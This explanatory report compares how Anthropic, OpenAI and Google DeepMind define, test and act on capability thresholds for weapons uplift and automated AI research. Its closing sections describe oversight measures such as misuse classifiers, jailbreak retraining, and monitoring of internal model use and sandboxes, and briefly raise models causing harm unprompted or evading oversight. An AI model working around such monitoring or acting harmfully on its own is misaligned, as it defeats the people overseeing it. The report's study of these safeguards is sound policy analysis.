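# Capability thresholds for weapons assistance and automated AI research: how they are defined, tested and used to control deployment

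## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, each publish a set of thresholds and test new models against them. This report covers two kinds. A model crosses a weapons threshold if it can significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It crosses an automated-research threshold if it can replace AI researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to add deployment controls, which limit how it releases the model and how people use it. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and vetting users.

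### The if-then structure

Each threshold is part of a conditional promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm with AI and how. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI then identifies the capability that would make the threat real, chooses tests that track it, and lists the safeguards it will require.

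For biological weapons the reasoning goes roughly like this. Some small groups would like to cause mass casualties and lack the expertise. A model that gave people with basic training the missing help would remove that obstacle. So OpenAI tests for that kind of help, and if it finds it, the company must have safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security around the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls.)

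Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to fill its role in one of those paths. In April 2026, Google added a lower level, the tracked capability level, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it, so measuring uplift requires a baseline for what the person could use instead. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. On either baseline, help counts as uplift even if a rival's chatbot already offers it for free.

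The if-then form lets people agree on how to respond to a dangerous model even if they disagree about when one will arrive. But it only works if every step is sound. A threat model can miss a route to harm, and a test can measure something other than the ability that matters.

### Origins

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, which included AI research. OpenAI called these levels speculative. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the risks it addressed were still beyond the capabilities of models at the time.

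That same month, a wider group of companies promised to publish similar frameworks at an international AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress in time for the next summit, in Paris. All three companies have since revised their documents, and Anthropic completely revised its own in February 2026.

### Why weapons and AI research

Under its 2025 criteria, OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the route to harm is plausible, the ability is measurable, the harm is severe, the danger is new compared with 2021, and the damage is either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI kept cybersecurity from its 2023 list but removed persuasion, which did not meet these criteria.

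Capability thresholds suit weapons assistance well because such assistance can let a single user cause mass harm. AI companies worry most about biological and chemical weapons. In 2023 OpenAI noted that these have less onerous material requirements than other weapons, so expertise is a larger part of the barrier to making them. Nuclear weapons also require fissile material and classified knowledge, and in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. In practice, a "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threshold is therefore often a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

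Companies set a threshold for automated research out of concern that it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, although speeding up AI research injures nobody directly. Dragan and colleagues warned that such models might help spread other models with critical capabilities, or might make AI capabilities escalate too fast to manage. OpenAI adds that new risks could then appear faster than its oversight practices could identify them. If so, a company that fails to notice a model crossing this threshold may also have too little time to respond when one crosses the weapons threshold.

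### Ability, tendency and remaining risk

Three questions about a model are easy to run together.

Most capability thresholds concern only what a model can do. OpenAI therefore runs its threshold tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined user may find a way around refusals. A model's inherent risk is the risk it would pose with no safeguards.

Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Propensities matter little for weapons assistance, because the human user brings the bad intent. They matter much more in automated research, where a model may work for long stretches with little supervision and could cause harm unprompted. Google therefore considers propensities when it judges models that have reached its research thresholds, but does not list them among the factors it considers for misuse.

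Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. A very capable model with strong safeguards may pose less residual risk than a weaker model with none.

Readers can misread policy changes if they confuse a model's capability with the risk that remains after safeguards. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models, where it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". Part of that was a change in what the labels meant. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI tested each model before mitigations and reran the same tests after them. It could release a model that first scored high if mitigations brought the score down to medium or lower. Since 2025, High has described capability alone. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens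 new routes. The more important change was that OpenAI dropped the fixed pass mark. Its leaders now decide, on the advice of an internal group, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### One model from first test to release

In this example, the model Heron, its developer and its scores are all invented. The developer follows Google's sequence of steps and uses some of OpenAI's paperwork.

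After a round of training, staff run routine automated tests on Heron. It scores 71% on a set of biology questions, compared with 52% for the company's last fully assessed model. It has barely improved on AI research tasks. Google uses light checks like these to decide whether a new version of a model differs enough from the last one to need a full assessment.

Heron's 71% is above the company's alert threshold of 65%. An alert threshold is a result set below the real threshold, to warn that a model may reach the real one before the next full assessment. Suppose the company thinks a score of about 85% would correspond to real danger, and its models have never gained more than 20 points between full assessments. It sets the alert threshold at 65%, which leaves a safety buffer of 20 points. As long as gains stay within 20 points, a model that scores under 65% cannot reach 85% before the next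 full assessment. If models start gaining 30 points between assessments, the buffer is too small, because a model at 64% could reach 94% before it is fully assessed again. For this reason, Google reserves the right to test more often or move its alert thresholds.

In practice, both the 85 and the 20 are guesses. Anthropic's first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", enough margin to cover a sixfold scale-up in training. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. It had no technique that could predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk minimal while abilities were rising smoothly with scale.

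The alert triggers a full assessment of Heron. This stage uses elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Outside experts probe the model, and the company may run a trial in which people attempt tasks with and without it. Even thorough elicitation can miss abilities that users later draw out. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

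The company then decides whether the model has crossed each threshold, though the evidence will probably not settle the question. The company would like rule-out evidence, which shows that a model lacks an ability, but such evidence gets scarcer as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated-research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it liked. At Heron's company, a committee of senior staff reads the test report. The committee cannot rule out the weapons capability, so it treats that threshold as crossed, but it judges that the model is far from the research threshold.

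So the company has to choose controls. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by a research institute on AI governance, groups current practice into five kinds:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- further training after the main run, for example to make the model refuse
- monitoring use
- controlling who gets access
- testing before deployment, which informs the release conditions and the design of the other safeguards

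Developers combine several safeguards because none is fully reliable, as Clifford told policymakers in *Preventing AI Misuse*. Under Anthropic's October 2024 plan, classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, read a user's request and score the answer as the main model writes it. Slower monitoring then checks the output, with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers against it. Vetted partners can get looser settings. Heron's company does much the same. It gives the public a version with blocking classifiers and gives a few vaccine laboratories a version that answers more of their questions.

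Before release, testers attack the model with its safeguards in place, and the company estimates the risk that remains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have only begun to explore structured ways of turning safeguard tests into risk estimates. For a model at a critical capability level, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the deployment is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI said it was still working towards safety cases of that rigour.

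Heron's reviewers may also consider marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what other available models already pose. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Heron adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements for this reason if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weaker than it looks, because it ties the minimum to whichever competitor is least careful. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision, which nobody outside the company can veto.

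The company releases Heron with a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. It keeps monitoring the model and may have to return to an earlier step because of what it finds. If users find a jailbreak, the company needs to repair the controls and may need to revise its risk estimate. If it later wants to let customers retrain Heron, or to publish the model's weights, the old assessment may no longer apply.

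### What a crossing limits

Heron's crossing led to limits on public release and on access to its weights, but the company's own staff can still use it much as before. Google likewise makes deployment controls for misuse thresholds mandatory only for external release, and it relies on background checks and access restrictions to deal with insiders. If Heron had crossed a research threshold, the review would also have covered high-risk internal uses, because an automated researcher works inside the company and controls that begin at public release would come too late.

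The table shows what crossing each threshold triggers in OpenAI's 2025 framework (High and Critical) and Google's 2026 framework (critical capability levels). Google's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, where a higher number means protection against stronger attackers.

| Threshold crossed | Public release | Internal use and further training | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
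| High, biological and chemical | Safeguards against misuse first | No specific limit | High security standard |
| High, AI self-improvement | Only the general rule that safeguards come first | No specific limit | High security standard |
| Critical, either area | Safeguards first | No further development until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards | Critical security standard, not yet specified in 2025 |
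| Critical capability level, CBRN | Safety case and review first | No deployment controls required | Level 2+ |
| Critical capability level, research acceleration | Safety case and review first | Same review for high-risk internal use; training may continue | Level 3 |
| Critical capability level, research automation | Safety case and review first | Same review for high-risk internal use; training may continue | Level 4 |

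Google recommends stronger protection for the weights of models that can automate AI research than for those that can assist with weapons. It reasons that the groups who would gain most from weapons help are poorly resourced and unlikely to carry out a sophisticated theft, while a stolen automated researcher could let its new owner quickly build far more powerful models. Google also says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

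Only OpenAI's Critical level applies to training itself, and its first real test was in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to that finding and to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began to monitor all internal use of Astra with tools. It estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

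The halt was partial, as some Astra training continued in environments that met the new security requirements while many other workloads waited to move there. The 2025 rule had required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI was writing those safeguards when the model was already in its research clusters.

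## How developers define the weapons thresholds

Each developer defines its weapons thresholds in a sentence or two, without a test score. Staff must therefore judge whether a set of results amounts to "significant" or "meaningful" help. Small differences in wording can determine whether a model like Heron needs stronger safeguards.

### The current wording

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons.

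The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July includes a known-weapons threshold (CB-1). A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and then use them.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold, High, covers models that can give "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so both companies have in mind someone like a recent biology graduate rather than a member of the public with no training.

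Anthropic defines its novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) using a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. To develop and deploy a new weapon capable of harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse, this team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of the specialist.

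A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control considers most dangerous. The second, which also covers known agents, is that it can run laboratory equipment and produce a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

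Google has a single critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches this level if the uplift it gives "low to medium resourced actors" in a set of reference scenarios results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google's framework doesn't include the scenarios or a figure for "severe". The tracked capability level uses the same actors and scenarios but has a lower threshold for harm.

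OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change soon. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had announced that day that it would change the framework to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, still groups its biological tests under High and Critical.

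| Threshold | Who gets help | Weapon and harm | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training | Chemical or biological; "catastrophic" | None stated | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | New chemical or biological; Covid-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
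| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical; thousands of casualties | Tools available in 2021 | Enables them to create the weapon |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Novel, or a regulated biological agent if the model works alone; possibly millions of deaths | None stated | Enables the expert, or does all the work |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN; "severe" | No generative AI | Uplift that adds expected harm |
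| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN; "significant but not severe" | No generative AI | Uplift that creates a material risk of attacks |

### Where the definitions diverge

In their thresholds for known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI describe the relevant people by their training, while Google describes them by their resources. An experienced scientist with no money therefore counts as a low-resourced actor for Google but not as a novice for OpenAI.

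The thresholds also cover different stages, with OpenAI's High threshold covering only the creation of a weapon and Anthropic's known-weapons threshold also covering its deployment. A model that enabled novices to make a weapon but could not help them use it would cross OpenAI's threshold. Whether it crossed Anthropic's would depend on whether "significantly help" can mean help with only part of the process.

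Anthropic says "catastrophic risk" generally refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Few attacks with known chemical weapons would cause harm that severe, but Anthropic names chemical weapons explicitly, so it presumably means something looser in the known-weapons threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But the upper two of that document's three CBRN tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI applies the same description of ability to harms that differ at least twentyfold. I take this to mean that the harm figure has little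 influence on whether a model crosses a threshold, since staff can test how much a model helps but not how many people would die.

None of the companies gives a number for "significant" or "meaningful" help. OpenAI comes closest to explaining these terms, with examples for each legal tier. In the middle tier, which matches High, a model provides the kind of accurate, detailed information a person would get from talking to a subject expert. A non-specialist would struggle to find this information online or in manuals, and it lets them troubleshoot successfully. Anthropic has said it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

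### The choice of baseline

Google and OpenAI both exclude modern chatbots from their baselines. For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic instead gives the example of a world where the best available AI models are from 2023. It states no baseline for known weapons.

The best models of 2023 could already explain published science and answer many technical questions. If a new model is only slightly better at these tasks, a team gains little compared with Anthropic's baseline but more compared with Google's. I doubt the difference matters much for novel weapons, because a 2023 model could not replace a world-leading specialist. It would matter more if Anthropic used the same baseline for known weapons, where novices need more basic help.

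All of these baselines are fixed in the past, which keeps a series of small gains from going unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 20% relative to the model before it. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never call the gain significant, even though the chance would have risen about sixfold after ten models (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

The drawback of using an old baseline is that it gets harder to recreate each year. Testers can bar a comparison group from using chatbots, but search engines now include generative AI, and a student who learned laboratory methods from a chatbot still knows them.

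The definitions also differ in how they handle awkward cases. The next three models are invented.

### A model that helps only experts

The first model saves experienced virologists months of work on a known agent, but it is no use to novices because its answers require years of laboratory practice to apply.

This model does not cross OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, because both require a model to help people with basic training. OpenAI's legal framework puts a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier. The model does not meet the novel-weapons threshold either, because the agent is known and the model has not replaced anybody.

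Now suppose that the experts are working on a novel agent. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires that the model "enable" an expert to develop it. If the experts would have succeeded anyway, speeding up their work does not obviously count as enabling it. But some projects run out of money or patience, and saving a few months could make the difference between success and failure. OpenAI would have to judge whether the model had enabled the experts.

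Google's definition does not settle whether a model that saves experts time would reach the threshold. Some experts have few resources, and saving them time could make an attack more likely.

A reasonable argument for leaving experts out of the known-weapons thresholds is that they are few and could already make these weapons, so the larger danger is that many more people become able to. But without experts in the thresholds, a model could make them ten times faster at producing known agents and not cross any Anthropic or OpenAI weapons threshold, as long as it still needed a human in the laboratory.

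### Why Anthropic dropped state programmes

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. A model that only made a programme's existing scientists faster would probably have met that threshold, because speeding up their work is a kind of uplift. It would not meet the current threshold, which requires a model to substitute for a scientist the programme lacks.

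Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold in May, giving as its only reason "to better track the threat model of concern". The new text suggests what that threat model is. Anthropic calls scarce expertise the primary barrier to developing new weapons, and says it is focused on teams that threat actors could realistically assemble. Many groups could raise a few million dollars and hire capable young scientists, but far fewer could find a world-leading specialist willing to help. A model that replaced the specialist would remove the main obstacle for all of those groups, whereas a state programme may be able to recruit a specialist anyway.

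The new wording also makes the threshold somewhat easier to test, because evaluators can compare a model's work with that of leading specialists but can hardly run an experiment on a state weapons programme. They still need to recruit some of those few hundred specialists, and a model's good performance on separate tasks would not prove that a team could succeed without a specialist.

State-backed teams are not excluded. The main thing lost is the old threshold's coverage of models that make an already competent programme faster.

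The February rewrite also changed the role of Anthropic's thresholds, which now appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, with a separate column for the company's own plans. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For the novel-weapons threshold, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past, probably including security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Its own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers, along with recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

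### A model that cannot help with the hardest step

The second model helps novices with every stage of making a known weapon except the hardest one.

OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to enable novices to create the weapon, so a model does not meet it if they all still fail at the hardest step. The novel-weapons threshold similarly requires that the team be able to take a new weapon from design to deployment, so a model does not meet it if the team still needs a specialist for one step. Anthropic's known-weapons threshold is less clear, because a model could "significantly help" people who still fail.

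In practice the hardest step is rarely impossible, so the easier steps matter a lot. In a hypothetical project with five independent steps, a novice has a 50% chance at each of the first four and a 1% chance at the last. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,600. If a model raises the first four chances to 90% each and leaves the last unchanged, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 150, which is about ten times as high.

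Google's definition handles increases in the chance of success best, at least on paper, because it is based on expected harm, which rises with any such increase. With OpenAI's definition, someone has to decide whether a 1 in 150 chance of success means that novices are now "enabled".

A company's view of which step is hardest also affects what it tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes practical laboratory skill, particularly tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and OpenAI's tests for High concentrate on those. For Critical, the company sees the bottlenecks as creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. This is a sensible use of limited testing time if OpenAI is right about the bottlenecks. If the real obstacle for novices is something else, such as obtaining materials, a model could do well on these tests without enabling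 anyone, or do poorly and still be dangerous because it helps with steps that OpenAI does not test.

The same difficulty arises when the model does the laboratory work itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the model to complete the full cycle without human intervention, so a model that needs human help even once does not meet it as worded. That seems too lenient for a model that does almost all the work. OpenAI has begun testing how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for what would be concerning.

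### A model that helps a few people in ten thousand

For the third model, suppose 10,000 biology graduates try to make a known weapon. Without the model, one succeeds. With it, four do.

Suppose a model raises the number of novices who succeed from one in 10,000 to four. The success rate has quadrupled, but 9,996 people still fail. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's reference to helping "individuals or groups" is no clearer, since it could mean a typical individual or the three extra people who succeed.

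OpenAI intends High to correspond to a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of chemical or biological terrorism. Frequency depends on both how many people try and how many of them succeed. If a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, and 100 people try each year, the expected rate rises from one success a century to one every 25 years. If only one person tries each year, it rises from one success in 10,000 years to one in 2,500. I would call only the first increase significant, though the model has the same ability in both cases. Whether a model meets this description of High therefore depends partly on how many people try, which can't be learned by testing the model.

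Google's definition also takes the size of the attack into account. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could mean either that the attacks themselves must be severe or that the expected total harm must be. Suppose each successful attack would kill 10,000 people and, with 100 attempts a year, the model adds 0.03 expected successful attacks. That is 300 additional expected deaths a year. This meets the definition on the first reading, because 10,000 deaths is severe by any standard, but might not on the second.

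The case also shows that a threshold can be set at a success rate too low for a study to detect. If 50 graduates with the model attempted the whole task, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one would succeed. A company concerned about a few successes in ten thousand cannot observe them directly, so it has to test parts of the task and extrapolate.

### What an intermediate level adds

Google's tracked level covers less severe harm than its main threshold. Without it, a model that could help someone kill dozens of people but not thousands would trigger no requirements under the CBRN part of the framework. At the tracked level, Google must apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and find it acceptable before external release. Google does not need a safety case, and it recommends no particular security level for the weights.

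The tracked level differs from an alert threshold because it concerns smaller attacks that are worth preventing for their own sake. It may still help with preparation, since a company that has built safeguards for a tracked model has less to do if the next model reaches the critical level.

An intermediate level also makes borderline decisions less consequential. A committee that must choose between full controls and none has a strong incentive to conclude that a borderline model falls just short. Under Google's arrangement, a model below the critical level may still need safeguards. However, Google gives no figure for either "significant" or "severe" harm, so outsiders cannot check which level a model belongs at.

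### Weapons that get less attention

Only Google still has a main threshold that covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, though its 2025 state-programme threshold also covered nuclear and radiological ones.

Building a nuclear weapon is physically difficult, and a model's ability to help with it is also hard to test. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If the correct answers are secret, a company without clearance cannot write good test questions or check a model's answers. OpenAI intends to keep working on threat models with national security bodies.

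These are good reasons for treating nuclear weapons separately. OpenAI also applies them to radiological weapons, but they are less convincing there because a radiological weapon does not require a nuclear explosion. Google's threshold nominally includes both, but its reference scenarios are not public, so it is hard to know how much attention they get.

OpenAI's definition of High includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological attacks could be worse, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This works if a model's abilities in biology and chemistry rise together. A model much stronger in chemistry than in biology could cross the threshold before the biological tests showed it.

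### Specialised biological tools

All of these thresholds apply to general-purpose models. Some AI tools do only one kind of biological work, such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function. Google's framework applies to models that display "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks, so it does not cover specialised tools, however capable. University laboratories make many of these tools and are not bound by any AI company's policy.

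The usual wording would fit such tools poorly in any case. They often take skill to use, so they mostly help experts, whom the thresholds for known weapons leave out. The definitions for novel weapons fit better, but a tool that does one design task very well would not replace a specialist from start to finish.

A general model can make a specialised tool more dangerous by operating it for someone who could not do so alone. Developers can detect this risk if they test the two together. OpenAI's Critical definition explicitly accounts for a model connected to tools, and Google tries to test models with the additions that users are likely to build around them. But a company can only test a model with tools that exist at the time. If a laboratory later publishes a better tool, a general model that was below the threshold could cross it without having changed.

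## How developers define the automated-research thresholds

The weapons thresholds concern what outsiders could do with a model, but the automated-research thresholds mostly concern what the developer does with it, since a company that trains a capable model will probably be the first to use it for AI research. The developer's own use gives it evidence that it lacks for weapons. Google tests conservatively for misuse because attackers may work harder than its own staff to draw out a dangerous ability, but it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It therefore lets itself judge the automated-research thresholds partly by how much its own research has sped up, though it is hard to work out how much of the progress AI caused.

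### The current wording

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples of these fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only AI research, which suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess.

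Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if either of two conditions holds. One condition, substitution, is met if its models could do all the work of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do the same work for $5 billion a year would qualify, but models that could replace only 95% of the staff would not, however little they cost.

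The other condition is acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling. Progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

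OpenAI calls its category AI self-improvement and has not changed the wording since April 2025. A model reaches High if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, for which OpenAI gives two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model causing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The faster pace must also last for several months.

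Google has two critical capability levels for AI research. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches acceleration level 1 when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches automation level 1 when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google gives no figure for "substantially". "Any team" is also ambiguous, because a model that could replace one unusually routine team might come years before a model that could replace whichever team Google chose. (Google also has a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness.)

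### From automated tasks to faster progress

These definitions use four quantities. The first is the share of research tasks that AI automates. The second is researcher productivity, which is how much a researcher gets done with AI compared with working without it. The third is the rate of progress, or how fast models improve. The fourth is the change in that rate, which is positive if progress is speeding up.

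A large rise in one of these can produce only a small rise in the next. Suppose AI does 60% of a company's research work ten times faster than people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 days for the human part and 6 for the AI part, so it goes about 2.2 times faster (100 / 46 ≈ 2.2). Even if the AI part took no time, the human part would still take 40 days, so the project could not go more than 2.5 times faster.

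OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). That ratio does not measure how much of the work still has to wait for people.

Limited computing power can reduce the gain further. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a company with 2.2 times as many ideas to test on the same chips must run smaller experiments or leave some ideas untested. Suppose, for example, that research labour and computing power contribute equally to algorithmic progress, so that progress grows with the square root of labour when the supply of chips is fixed. Then 2.2 times as much labour produces only about 1.5 times as much progress (√2.2 ≈ 1.5).

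Anthropic explains a doubled rate of progress by starting with a year in which a company trains with 3 times more compute and its algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times more compute. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because the gains multiply, that is equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times more compute, not 18.

Automated research speeds up algorithmic progress more than growth in the supply of chips, at least at first. If compute still grows only threefold in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). So in this example, algorithmic progress has to triple in speed for overall progress to double.

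The invented company falls far short of that, even though AI does most of its research work at ten times human speed. Its algorithms improve about fivefold in a year instead of threefold (3^1.5 ≈ 5), so its total gain is about 15 times instead of 9. That is roughly 1.2 times the normal rate of progress (log 15 / log 9 ≈ 1.2).

The square root is an assumption, and the loss would be smaller if AI also helped researchers get more out of each experiment. But Anthropic itself says that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

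The rate of progress can also double once and then stay constant, as when a company's yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 81-fold and remains there. If the gain in the following year is instead 6,561-fold (81 × 81), the rate has doubled again. This second pattern is closer to what people mean by recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the development of the next.

In the same units, the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator would mean a gain of about 59,000 times if it lasted a year (9^5 = 59,049). The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts in model generations and uses a 2024 baseline, but it suggests that Anthropic's acceleration condition is much easier to meet than OpenAI's.

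| Threshold | What must be true | Quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Share of tasks | Cost of those staff, times five |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, plausibly through automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Rate, and change in rate | Expected rate and fastest past rate, both without significant AI help |
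| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong assistant | Productivity | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Share of tasks, roughly | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Rate | 2024 |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made progress substantially faster | Rate | Historical rates |
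| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any team improving AI | Share of tasks | Roughly comparable cost |

### What a crossing demands

Google recommends level 3 security on RAND's scale for its acceleration threshold and level 4 for its automation threshold, in addition to a safety case that also covers high-risk internal use. Roughly, level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders, and level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states. However, Google can accept less if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks.

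At OpenAI, the only requirement specific to High self-improvement is the High security standard. However, a model at High or Critical in any tracked category also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the danger that the model causes harm unprompted. In that report, OpenAI might argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, or that people and other models would catch it. Reaching Critical triggers the halt in development.

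OpenAI has recently tightened its internal controls for other reasons. After the Hugging Face incident, it began requiring stronger isolation for research workloads that run model-written code. It also requires monitoring whenever a model above a certain strength uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In September, OpenAI added that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes for research and close monitoring for internal deployment. A model that reached High self-improvement could therefore face substantial internal controls,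 even though that threshold does not require them.

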